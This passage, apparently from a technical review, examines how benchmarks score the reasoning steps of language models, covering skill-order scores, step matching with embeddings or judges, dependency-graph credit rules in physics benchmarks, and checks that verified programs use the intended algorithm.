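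In separate tests of each sub-task, the six models scored between 11% and 29% on "extracting quantitative data from text", yet they solved at least 78% of the school mathematics questions, nearly all of which require taking numbers from a text. The low scores probably reflect how the sub-tasks were chosen, worded or graded more than the models' ability to extract numbers.

### The right skills in the wrong order

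Suppose a shop takes 10% off a $100 coat and then accepts a $5 coupon. The price is $85, but a solver who subtracts the coupon first gets $85.50. Both solutions calculate a percentage and subtract a fixed amount, so their skill sets are identical and every overlap score is 1.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, score the order separately. They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, and their "skills" are instruction files that an agent can open, not abilities inside the model. This makes selection easier to observe, because the log shows which files the agent opened. If S is the set of skills it selected and R the set it needed, then

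selection = 2 |R ∩ S| / (|R| + |S|)

which is the F1 score of skill precision and recall. A second score measures how many of the key steps in the files the agent carried out, with no credit for steps it only claims to have done. The order score is

order = (sum of w × q over all required pairs) / (sum of w over all required pairs)

A required pair is two steps or skills that must come in a particular order. As in a dependency graph, steps that can come in either order don't form a pair. The weight w is the pair's importance, and q, between 0 and 1, reflects whether the agent kept the order and correctly passed on the intermediate result. The coat problem has one pair, and the solver who starts with the coupon gets 0 for it.

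A fourth score covers final checks, such as validating an output file. Task success is a separate result. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that agents rarely completed without the right files. They then compared libraries containing only those files with libraries that also had five distractors, three of them similar to the right files.

| Agent | Library | Tasks passed | Selection | Key steps | Order |
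|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | right files only | 88% | 100% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with distractors | 80% | 90% | 77.2% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | right files only | 72% | 98% | 72.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | with distractors | 70% | 78% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | right files only | 18% | 92% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | with distractors | 14% | 44% | 44.5% | 34.5% |

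Gemini's success rate hardly changed when the distractors were added, but its selection score fell by 20 points while its scores for key steps and order rose. A single process score would have obscured these opposite changes. The selection score may be somewhat harsh, though, because it counts reading a file as selecting it. An agent can lose points for carefully opening a distractor, seeing that it doesn't apply and closing it.

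The process scores were also useful for choosing training examples. Training Qwen3.5-9B on all successful attempts raised its success rate from 14% to 18%, while training it only on those with high process scores raised it to 32%. Without the order score in the filter, the success rate was 26%, and without the key-step score it was 16%. These percentages seem to come from about 50 test runs, so the effect of the order score amounts to three runs, but the effect of the key-step score is large enough to take more seriously.

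## Matching written steps to reference steps

Comparing written steps with reference steps can catch mistakes that sub-skill labels miss, such as "20 × 17 = 360". The evaluator splits the model's reasoning into steps, pairs them with reference steps, decides which pairs match and turns the matches into a score. How the evaluator does each of these can change the score.

### Splitting and pairing

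The simplest way to split a solution into steps is at the end of each sentence. *WikiWhy* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) did this for explanations of about 9,400 causes and effects from Wikipedia. But a sentence may contain two inferences, or none. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about images, used GPT-4o to split answers into steps and sort them into inferences, image descriptions and background information. Its precision score ignores background information, so a model can't raise the score by restating the question.

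Take the shorter reference for the card and envelope question:

1. The gcd of 20 and 17 is 1.
2. The lcm is the product divided by the gcd.
3. 20 × 17 = 340.
4. The answer is 340.

Suppose a model writes five steps:

| Model's step | Reference steps it covers |
|---|---|
| "Cards come in packs of 20 and envelopes in packs of 17." | none |
| "The gcd is 1, and the lcm is the product divided by the gcd." | 1 and 2 |
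| "20 × 17 = 340." | 3 |
| "So the answer is 340." | 4 |
| "Check: 340 is 17 packs of cards and 20 packs of envelopes." | none |

Then

step recall = reference steps found / all reference steps = 4/4 = 1

step precision = model steps that match / all model steps = 3/5 = 0.6

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75

The numerators differ because one model step covers two reference steps. Ho and colleagues, *MMBoundary* (2025) and *THINK-Bench* (2025) therefore keep separate counts.

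*DRFLOW* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the steps of a workflow, instead lets each step belong to only one pair. In the example, this leaves reference step 1 or 2 unmatched, so recall falls to 3/4 and F1 to 0.67 even though the solution is complete.

Separate counts have the opposite weakness, because they reward repetition. If the model wrote "So the answer is 340" five more times, its precision would rise from 3/5 to 8/10, but one-to-one pairing would lower it to 3/10. In this example, splitting the original answer's second sentence in two before pairing makes both rules agree on a recall of 1 and a precision of 4/6.

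The evaluator also has to combine results from many questions. Ho and colleagues add up the counts from all questions before computing a score, which gives long explanations more weight. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, compute a score for each question and average them, so every question has the same weight.

### What counts as a match

A language model that judges matches needs a rule for steps that are worded differently from the reference. The instructions in *DRT* (2026) accept a step that reproduces the reference's "core logical transition or intermediate result", even if the model being judged merges or splits steps. *DRFLOW* tells its judge to reject a step that merely mentions a nearby topic. Under this rule, "we should think about common factors" wouldn't match "the gcd is 1". Cheng and colleagues also require the matching passage to be the same kind of step as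 the reference step, such as doing arithmetic or drawing a conclusion.

These rules only help if the model writes down its steps. In the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2VL-2B answered 36.3% of questions correctly when told to think step by step, but its answers contained only 3.3% of the reference steps. They attribute such low scores to small open models often ignoring the instruction to show their reasoning, so a score that low is almost no evidence of which method the model used.

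### ROSCOE and similarity between steps

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, developed an early set of scores for step-by-step reasoning. Most of them use embeddings, as BERTScore does, but compare whole steps as well as single tokens. If hᵢ is a step in the model's solution and r is the set of reference steps, then

r-align(hᵢ → r) = (1 + the largest cosine between hᵢ and any step in r) / 2

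A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1, and a step with a cosine of 0 still gets 0.5. The same formula can score the model's steps without a reference by comparing them with the sentences of the question.

Three of the scores apply the formula to a reference. Reasoning Alignment is the average of r-align over the model's steps, so it is a graded version of precision. Redundancy is the lowest r-align value among those steps, so one irrelevant step brings it down. Missing Step is calculated in the other direction, by matching each reference step to the closest step in the model's solution and taking the lowest value.

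For example, if three model steps have best cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their alignments are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Reasoning Alignment is 0.82 and Redundancy is 0.6. The evaluator doesn't need to choose a threshold for a match, but also doesn't learn whether the third step matched a reference step.

ROSCOE has 18 scores in four families:

| Family | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Steps or tokens with the question, the reference or each other | Missing Step |
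| Semantic similarity | Mainly whole solutions with the question or the reference | Semantic Coverage |
| Logical inference | Two sentences at a time, for contradictions | Self-Consistency |
| Language coherence | The wording of the steps | Grammar |

The logical scores use a model trained to detect when one sentence contradicts another. Since it compares only two sentences at a time, it can't check whether a conclusion follows from several earlier steps together.

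Golovneva and colleagues tested the scores on two sets of solutions. For the first, they planted errors, such as a missing step or a wrong calculation, in half of the reference solutions from six datasets. For the second, experts labeled errors in solutions that language models had written for five other datasets. They measured success with Somers' D. For a randomly chosen pair of solutions, one with an error and one without, D is the chance that the score ranks them correctly minus the chance that it ranks them the wrong way round.

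On planted errors, the best ROSCOE family reached a D of 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the dataset, while the best older metric reached 0.28 to 0.51. On errors that experts labelled, the best ROSCOE results were lower, at 0.54 to 0.82. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, D was 0.64, which means ROSCOE ranked about 82% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties.

These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the highest among several scores and types of error. An evaluator who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower figures. The main tests also compared solutions only with the question, so they provide little evidence about scores that need a reference, such as Missing Step.

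The scores had some weaknesses on mathematics. The logical scores reached 0.92 on a dataset of deductive arguments but only 0.33 on competition mathematics. On ASDIV, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, the alignment scores reached 0.88 with embeddings that the researchers had trained on similar planted errors, but no more than 0.52 with two ready-made embedding models. That training therefore seems to account for much of the scores' ability to detect a changed equation.

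Thresholds didn't carry over between datasets either. For one score, a cut-off of about 0.95 detected repeated steps in one dataset but would have flagged nearly every solution in another, including undamaged ones.

### Checking similarity matches against people

Ho and colleagues compared their matching, which uses BERTScore with a threshold, with the opinions of three students, who judged whether each explanation was similar to the reference and whether it was correct. These two judgments correlated strongly (0.82, where 1 is perfect), so similarity to the reference was a reasonable guide to correctness. But the automatic scores measured similarity poorly. The best of them, an F1 that takes order into account, correlated only 0.35 with the students' judgments of similarity.

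Barrios and Jin use a newer method on 6,372 questions about images. A written step can match a reference step if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is at least 0.35. The program then forms one-to-one pairs, starting with the most similar. A person who couldn't see the program's results checked 100 possible pairs and reached the same result for 84.

The program accepted 53 pairs, and the person rejected 16 of them (30%). These were the only disagreements. Both rejected all 47 pairs below the threshold, so the program missed no true matches in this sample. Barrios and Jin stress this perfect agreement and take it to show that the program never matches unrelated steps, but false matches can only occur among the pairs the program accepted.

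The sample deliberately included many borderline pairs, so the error rate in normal use is probably below 30%. But every error was one that would raise a model's score.

### Giving the reference steps to a judge

A language model can compare meanings more flexibly than a fixed threshold on embedding similarity. *LlamaV-o1* (2025) turns criteria much like ROSCOE's into instructions for a judge model, which rates each quality from 1 to 10. An alignment rating of 7 or 8 means that most steps agree with the reference, with minor deviations. A judge is easier to check if it gives a separate verdict on each reference step.

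Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, used such a judge for MedThink-Bench. The benchmark has 500 difficult questions from ten medical fields, including diagnosis, treatment and pharmacology. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question in steps, and a third settled disagreements. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the model's whole explanation (its rationale) and the expert steps, and decided whether the rationale supported each step:

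score = expert steps that the rationale supports / all expert steps

This is step recall. It doesn't require splitting the model's text, so a long sentence can support several expert steps.

One question describes a 62-year-old man who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke. He develops a fever and a cough with pus, and an X-ray shows a new shadow on one lung. The question asks which microorganism is the most likely cause. Zhou and colleagues show how Llama-3.3-70B did on the three expert steps:

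| Expert step | In the model's rationale? |
|---|---|
| The blood count and temperature suggest a bacterial infection | yes |
| New symptoms a week after admission suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia | yes |
| In early cases without a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause | no |

The model wrongly chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* but scored 2 out of 3. Unlike a zero for the answer, this score shows that the model recognised the type of pneumonia and then picked the wrong microorganism.

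But the score does not reflect another mistake. The rationale describes a white-cell count of 8,900 as "slightly elevated", although that is within the normal adult range. The first step still counts in full, because recall measures only whether the expert's point is there.

### How well the judge agreed with experts

Zhou and colleagues had medical experts score the rationales of twelve models, then compared those scores with the automatic ones. They calculated a separate correlation for each model, so the results below are given as ranges. Kendall's tau measures how closely two methods agree on the order of the twelve models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

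| Method | Correlation with expert scores | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text similarity (BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore) | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

With no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the judge and the experts ordered only 4 of the 66 pairs of models differently. Without the expert steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps a question needed. It gave every model a score between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The text-similarity metrics had the expert rationales but still did poorly, so the good result needed both the reference and a judge able to use it.

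How much the agreement proves depends on whether the experts worked from the annotated steps, and the paper describes their task in two ways. In one passage, they decide for themselves how many steps a question needs and count how many the rationale contains. In another, they check whether each annotated step is present. The second description fits better with the paper's error analysis, which reports the judge's precision and recall against the experts, because those figures are hard to calculate unless the judge and the experts assessed the same steps.

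If the second account is right, the experts and the judge worked through the same checklist. The high correlation then shows that the judge can apply a checklist much as experts do, but not that the checklist covers everything an independent doctor would look for. The comparison would also be unfair to the judge that wasn't given the expert steps, because it had to make its own list.

The experts weren't independent of the rationales, even if they couldn't see them while grading. According to the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, the same ten people annotated the data and evaluated the models. A stronger test would be to have doctors who had never seen the reference steps grade a sample.

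In the error analysis, the judge's individual verdicts had an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.84, so the experts rejected about 15% of what it accepted and it missed about 16% of what they accepted. In one case, it gave credit for reasoning that Qwen3-32B had tried and then rejected. This mistake may be more common with models that explore several ideas before answering, because the right step can appear in the text without being part of the final argument.

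### Choice of judge and cost

The judge's size made a large difference to the scores. Zhou and colleagues had ten models grade the same rationales, written by Llama-3.3-70B. The larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small ones, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave between 0.70 and 0.89, evidently because they accepted steps too readily. Rewording the instructions for GPT-4o-mini had much less effect, with averages between 0.54 and 0.57.

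The larger judges may have accepted different steps even though their averages are similar. Before a fuller test with planted errors, an easy check is to include a few reference steps from unrelated questions. A judge that accepts those is too lenient.

| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| All text-similarity metrics | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 52 minutes |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B as judge | 311 minutes |
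| Experts | 3,708 minutes |

The experts took about 62 hours on average. That average probably covers one model's 500 answers, which would be about seven and a half minutes per answer. GPT-4o-mini took 1.4% of the experts' time and cost about 80 cents. These figures leave out the work of writing the expert steps, but the evaluator writes those steps only once and can reuse them for every new model.

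### Long answers and short answers

Adding text to a rationale never lowers its recall. In the pneumonia question, a rationale could list the most common cause of every type of pneumonia, which would include the third expert step without applying it to the patient. This may affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 answered 69% of the MedThink-Bench questions correctly and MedGemma-27B answered 38%, yet MedGemma had the highest reasoning score. As an explanation, Zhou and colleagues point to partly sound reasoning behind wrong answers and flawed reasoning behind right ones. Differences in the length of the rationales could also contribute, and this can't be ruled out from recall alone.

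Padding lowers precision only if precision measures matches with the reference. Jiang and colleagues also accept a step that isn't in the reference if it is logically correct or describes the image accurately. *VCR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about videos, similarly uses GPT-4o to judge whether each step is accurate in light of the reference. Both versions of precision therefore give credit for true steps from any method.

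The card and envelope question shows the difference. Suppose a second solution tries the multiples of 20 until it reaches 340, which takes 17 steps, and a third gives the five-step solution above followed by this search. With separate counts for matches:

| Solution | Recall | Precision (matches) | Precision (true steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common divisor, 5 steps | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Search, 17 steps | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
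| Both, 22 steps | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |

Recall can't distinguish the first solution from the third, and the precision of true steps can't distinguish any of them. The precision of matches separates all three, but it also lowers the first solution's score for a harmless check. An evaluator can avoid that by recording extra steps separately. The judge in *DRT* counts valid extra steps, such as checks, apart from those the reference needs. It also separately records matched steps that rely on invented values or unsupported assumptions. Jiang and colleagues add a separate score for the share of steps that help answer the question.

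Precision alone has the opposite flaw, because a model can score well by writing only a few safe steps. Barrios and Jin found this pattern in 19 of the 20 models they tested, using references that averaged 11.6 steps.

| Model | Average steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.3 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.6 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

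GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy of the 20 models (58%) but the eighth-highest F1. Barrios and Jin call this pattern "cherry-picking" and argue that low recall reflects real omissions, since Gemini's results show that higher recall is possible. But they pair steps one-to-one, which limits the recall of a short answer. An answer with 5.3 steps can match at most 46% of 11.6 reference steps, so GPT-5's recall is about as high as its length allows.

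Some of the missing steps may also be unnecessary. The references combine the steps of four models, which probably makes them longer than most single solutions. For a question about which way a dog is walking, the six reference steps cover the person walking it, the dog's head, its body, the motion blur, the leash and the conclusion. A solution that used only the head and body to conclude that the dog was walking to the right would be well supported, but would match only three of the six steps.

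Training can also make a model's answers longer. When Barrios and Jin rewarded InternVL3.5-4B for both correct answers and steps that resembled the reference, its answers grew from 3.8 to 9.5 steps. Recall rose from 0.33 to 0.81 with no loss of precision, while accuracy rose from 38% to 46%. Since recall rose far more than accuracy, some of the recall gain may come from writing out more of what the reference contains.

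Barrios and Jin also adjust F1 for order:

ordered F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of matched steps in the reference's order)

The share is the length of the longest series of matched steps that keeps the reference's order, divided by the number of matched steps. It was below 60% for every model with an F1 above 0.66. The paper treats this as a failure to organise reasoning coherently, but that conclusion is too strong for questions like the one about the dog, where a solver can notice the head, the body and the leash in any order. The paper acknowledges that the score doesn't account for dependencies between steps.

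## Scoring a solution as a graph of dependent steps

Scoring steps as an ordered list or an unordered set ignores which steps depend on which. The dependency graph for the card and envelope problem records these dependencies.

Such a graph is called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Its nodes here are steps, and its arrows run from each step to the later steps that rely on it. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting step, so no step relies on itself, even indirectly. A step's ancestors are all the steps it relies on, directly or through other steps.

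### Formulas as nodes

*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to score physics solutions. The problems and worked solutions come from a book of PhD qualifying questions from American universities. A language model picks out the formulas that mark real progress in each solution, leaving out routine algebra. It copies these formulas unchanged and lists the earlier formulas that each one directly depends on. Every formula it keeps must lead to a final answer. Fixed rules and a language model then check the graph.

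Here is a small graph of the same kind. A ball of mass m swings down from height H, hits an identical ball at rest and sticks to it. How much mechanical energy do the balls lose? (The problem is adapted from one that Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) give in *PhysReason*, a benchmark of 1,200 physics problems.)

| Formula | What it expresses | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| F1: mgH = ½mv² | The first ball's speed v before the collision | – |
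| F2: mv = 2mv′ | Conservation of momentum, with v′ the speed of the joined balls | – |
| F3: v′ = ½√(2gH) | The speed of the joined balls in terms of H | F1, F2 |
| F4: ΔE = mgH − mv′² | Energy at the start minus energy after the collision | – |
| F5: ΔE = ½mgH | The answer | F3, F4 |

### Testing whether two formulas are equivalent

A solver may write F4 as ΔE = m(gH − v′²), so comparing characters isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues compare formulas with a two-stage program that doesn't use a language model.

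The first stage rewrites constants in a standard form. Coulomb's law, for example, can contain either k or 1/(4πε₀), which are the same quantity. The program also fills in any values given in the problem.

In the second stage, the program picks one variable at random as the target, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, and solves both formulas for the target. Suppose the target is ΔE, with m = 3, g = 10, H = 5 and v′ = 4. Then F4 gives 150 − 48 = 102, and the solver's version gives 3 × (50 − 16) = 102. If the solver had used the mass of one ball instead of two for the joined balls, its formula would be ΔE = mgH − ½mv′², which gives 126.

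The program repeats this with new targets and values until it has at least ten usable trials, with a limit of 40 attempts. It accepts the formulas as equivalent only if the solutions agree in every usable trial, to within about one part in a million. Repetition helps when formulas differ only in a very small term, because the difference can be undetectable when the program solves for one variable but clear when it solves for another. Zhao and colleagues give an example where a single trial would miss the difference about half the time, but ten trials would miss it about once in a thousand.

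The random values are positive because most physical quantities are. Kepler's third law can be written with either √(a³) or a√a, and these agree only if the orbit's size, a, is positive.

The test can also reject formulas that a physicist would treat as the same, such as F1 and the version with the mass cancelled, gH = ½v². If the program picks m as the target, F1 has the solution m = 0, while the other formula doesn't contain m and has no solution. By the published procedure, that one disagreement is enough to reject the match. With four variables and ten trials, the program picks m at least once in 94% of tests. The paper also reports failures with formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem, and with some integral and vector notation that the program parses incorrectly.

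### Credit for ancestors

Solvers often skip a step or write it in a form the program doesn't recognise. Zhao and colleagues therefore give credit for a matched formula and for everything it relies on:

score = |matched formulas plus all their ancestors| / |all formulas in the reference|

The paper contrasts this with two simpler rules. One counts only the matched formulas, so it is a form of step recall. The other, prefix credit, also counts every formula that comes before a match in the reference.

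| The solution states | Matches only | Prefix credit | Ancestor credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F3, F4 and F5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| F4 only | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| F1 to F4, then a wrong answer | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| F5 only | 1/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The first two rows show the advantages of ancestor credit. A solver who leaves out F2 but correctly reaches F3 loses no credit, and one who writes only the energy balance F4 doesn't get credit for the unrelated F1 to F3.

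The last two rows show the drawback. A solver who works through F1 to F4 but makes a mistake in the final substitution gets 4/5, while a solver who writes only the answer gets 5/5. Counting matches alone gives the first solver 4/5 and the second 1/5.

The bare answer may come from memory, a guess or another method. A physicist may know that when a moving ball sticks to an identical one at rest, the pair loses half of the kinetic energy, so the answer is half of mgH. This reasoning is sound, but ancestor credit would also give the physicist credit for the momentum equation F2, which they never wrote down. In the card and envelope graph, an answer of 340 that matched the last essential step would earn credit for Euclid's algorithm even if `by_search` or `by_constant` produced it.

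Ancestor credit therefore measures how far a solution progresses towards the answer. It can't show that the solver took the intended steps. False formulas don't lower the score, so a solution that states the wrong momentum equation and still gives F5 gets full marks.

This rule is deliberate. The instructions for building the graphs require that a correct final answer earn full marks, which is reasonable for a physics exam. To judge the method, an evaluator can keep the graph but report matched formulas and credited ancestors separately. A result of one matched formula and four credited ancestors shows that the solution contains almost no working.

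### Full marks for "Q = 0"

The paper prints one complete reference graph, with 24 formulas. The problem gives an electric field and asks for the charge density that produces it, then for the total charge Q. The last formula is Q = 0, and the other 23 are its ancestors. A solution containing only "Q = 0" therefore scores 24/24, which includes credit for the charge density it never states.

In this example, the solver wouldn't need to guess. The language model that rewrote the problem was told not to give hints, but its formatting instructions for the second part give the final answer as Q = 0.

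The graph also contains an error. The problem gives the field's strength as A e^(−br)/r, and the tenth formula correctly gives that field's divergence, which is proportional to the charge density. But the twelfth formula, which supposedly follows from the tenth and eleventh, gives the divergence of a different field, A e^(−br)/r². The units listed for A also fit r² rather than r, so the problem statement is probably missing an exponent.

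A model that correctly solves the problem as printed will get a density that contradicts the reference. But the total charge is zero for both fields, so a model that writes Q = 0 also gets credit for the reference's density. Counting only the matches would at least leave the disagreement visible, so someone could find the error.

### What the theorems prove

The *PRISM Physics* project page describes the graph and the scoring rule as provably optimal, and claims that ancestor credit avoids both too much and too little credit. The proofs rest on two assumptions:

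- A single formula is always enough to justify credit for another. In the example, F3 alone justifies credit for F1. This excludes cases where two formulas together would justify credit for a third but neither would alone.
- A prerequisite comes earlier in the reference solution than the formula that relies on it. This rules out loops.

The first theorem shows that every set of relations satisfying these assumptions corresponds to exactly one DAG, and every DAG to exactly one such set. Drawing the relations as arrows therefore neither loses nor adds information.

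The second theorem proves that if a scoring rule credits every matched formula, every ancestor of a credited formula, and nothing else, then it credits exactly the matched formulas and their ancestors. This is true, but it follows almost immediately from the conditions. Because one of those conditions is ancestor credit, the theorem can't show that ancestor credit is fair. It also doesn't determine how much each formula is worth, so weighting them equally is a separate choice.

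Neither theorem shows that the arrows in a particular graph are right, or that a solver who reached F5 used F1 to F4. Zhao and colleagues justify ancestor credit by saying that the later formulas logically require the earlier ones. That holds for the reference derivation, but a different derivation may not need the earlier formulas.

(Anyone who implements the method should follow the published algorithm. The paper's formal definition of when one formula justifies another has the direction reversed.)

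### Results and agreement with experts

In 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 29.4% of final answers right and scored 54.1% at the step level. On the hard problems, the figures were 22.0% and 50.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scoring only final answers severely underestimates reasoning ability.

The gap is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the scoring rule produces much of it. If a right answer always earns full marks, any partial credit for a wrong one raises the step-level score above the final-answer score. On the same assumption, GPT-5 averaged about 35% on the problems it got wrong ((54.1 − 29.4) / 70.6). This figure is more useful because it shows how far the model got when it failed.

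The step-level score can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 23.3% and 24.0% of final answers right, but their step-level scores were 47.3% and 41.2%. Grok-4 may have made more progress on the problems it failed, or it may just have written out more formulas.

Zhao and colleagues checked the scores against human judgment on DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems, ten from each area of physics. Two experts scored each solution, and a third settled large differences. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

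| Scoring method | tau-b with the experts |
|---|---|
| Graph with ancestor credit | 0.346 |
| LLM judge | 0.294 |
| *PhysReason*'s step scorer | 0.213 |

All three values are modest. If there were no ties, a tau-b of 0.346 would mean that the graph score put about 67% of pairs of solutions in the same order as the experts, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the graph score to decide which of two individual solutions is better.

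The lead over the LLM judge is also uncertain. The paper tests whether each value differs from zero, but not whether the values differ from each other. Its p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 for each value, about twice the gap between the graph and the judge. The judge also gave only 0 or 1, so it couldn't distinguish a nearly complete solution from one that got almost nothing right. A judge that gave partial marks would have been a fairer comparison.

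The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph either, because the two methods differ in more than ancestor credit. *PhysReason*'s scorer uses a language model to find and compare steps, whereas the graph method uses the equivalence program. Scoring the same matches with and without ancestor credit would show what the graph adds. The experts also appear to have co-authored the paper, so they may already agree with how it assigns credit.

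The judge that Zhou and colleagues tested on medical questions had a much higher tau, 0.88, but that figure isn't comparable because it measured agreement on the ranking of twelve models. Each model's score was averaged over hundreds of answers, which removes much of the error in individual scores. The graph score may also rank models better than it ranks single solutions, but it was tested on only 70 solutions from one model, so we can't tell from that test.

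### *PhysReason*: scoring each step separately

The scorer in *PhysReason* treats the reference as a list. For each reference step, a language model finds the relevant part of the solution, wherever it appears. The step then earns half a mark for the right formula and half for the right result:

score = (1/n) × Σ (½ × formulaᵢ + ½ × valueᵢ)

Here n is the number of reference steps, and formulaᵢ and valueᵢ are each 1 if that part of step i is right.

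The two-ball problem would have three steps: find v from F1, find v′ from F2, and find ΔE from F4. A bare answer earns only 1/6, for the value in the last step. A solution that gets everything right except the final value earns 5/6. Ranking that solution above the bare answer makes more sense for judging the method, because no step earns credit for another.

Separate scoring can penalize one mistake more than once. If a solver makes a mistake in v but applies every later formula correctly, all three values are wrong and the score falls to 1/2. The scorer therefore also reports the first step that lost marks.

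In one example, a car stops for a line of children crossing a road. The line is 6 metres long, the road is 6 metres wide, and the children walk at 0.5 metres per second. The model's first two steps, on how the car brakes, are correct. The third step leaves out the length of the line, so the fourth gives a crossing time of 12 seconds instead of 24. The scorer places the error in the third step and treats the fourth as inheriting it.

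Zhang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error. Their method found the right step in 97% to 98% of cases. Language models that were given the solution and the reference and asked to find the error directly did so in only 33% to 38% of cases.

The tau-b of 0.213 that Zhao and colleagues found for the same scorer comes from a different test, which may be why it seems at odds with this result. They measured how well the scorer judges the quality of whole solutions relative to one another, not how well it finds the first error. They also used different problems and ran their own copy of the scorer. Success at locating errors is therefore not enough reason to trust the total mark.

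A list of steps is also enough to locate an error, but tracing the error's consequences requires a graph. If a solver gets F1 wrong, the graph shows that F3 and F5 are at risk and F4 is not, while a list shows only that F2 to F5 come later. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which rates four aspects of a derivation against a reference, has a similar limit. It acknowledges that its ratings locate weaknesses but don't establish their causal order.

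### Graphs of causes and graphs of the model's own steps

The arrows can also represent physical causes instead of steps in a derivation, as they do in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, CausalPhys, has 3,062 multiple-choice questions about images and videos, each with a causal graph drawn by a person with scientific training. The nodes are objects, their attributes and events. One question is whether two glass vases like the one shown can fit inside each other. They can't, because each has a narrow opening above a wider body. The graph includes the vase and its shape.

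A judge model reads the tested model's explanation and answers true or false for each part of the graph. Two of the resulting scores are

entity score = nodes the explanation mentions / all nodes

relation score = arrows the explanation states / all arrows

The judge must answer false if the explanation only weakly implies a relation, or mentions a cause and its effect without connecting them. The scoring gives no ancestor credit, so a model that reaches the right answer gets no points for reasons it didn't give.

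The difference matters in an experiment where Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B in several ways and tested it on questions left out of the training data.

| Training | Right answers | Entity score | Relation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Answers only | 67.6% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Answers and explanations based on the graphs | 70.7% | 59.7% | 25.5% |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 14 points while the relation score fell by more than half. A scoring rule that credited every cause behind a right answer would probably have hidden this fall.

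Tang and colleagues interpret it as the model becoming a "guesser". That is possible, but a model trained to output only a letter may also have learned to write shorter explanations without changing how it chooses the letter. The higher relation score in the last row is partly expected, because those explanations were written from the same kind of graph that the score uses. This version also improved from 58.3% to 62.3% on PhysBench, a separate benchmark, without further training, which is better evidence.

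Across the 11 models tested without this training, the best average relation score was 30.5%, from InternVL3-78B, although it mentioned 69.7% of the entities. The instructions specify a one-sentence explanation in one place and up to eight sentences in another, which may have lowered the relation scores because a model that writes one sentence can't state many relations. The judging seems fairly reliable. On 320 examples, GPT-5.4 agreed well with a human on relations (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the main results used GPT-4o as the judge.

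A graph can describe the model's solution instead of a reference. *DAG-Math* (2025) does this for mathematics and uses the graph's structure as well as the answer to distinguish correct solutions from "perfect" ones. On problems from AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct solutions averaged 30.2 steps and its perfect ones averaged 23.3. Like other scores that don't use a reference, this one can't show whether a solution used the intended method.

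## Checking whether a program uses the intended algorithm

Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. On a list of a million numbers, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs about 20 million. Yet a formal proof of correctness can't distinguish them, because both meet the usual specification for sorting, that the output contains the input's items in sorted order.

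Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, therefore added a second check to their benchmark of 77 classical algorithms. A model writes each program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, using one of three languages designed for such proofs. Software verifies the proof, and an LLM judge then decides whether the program implements the algorithm that the problem describes. Converted from percentages into numbers of programs, the results for two of the models were:

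| Model | Language | Verified | Also accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Lean | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 18 | 9 |

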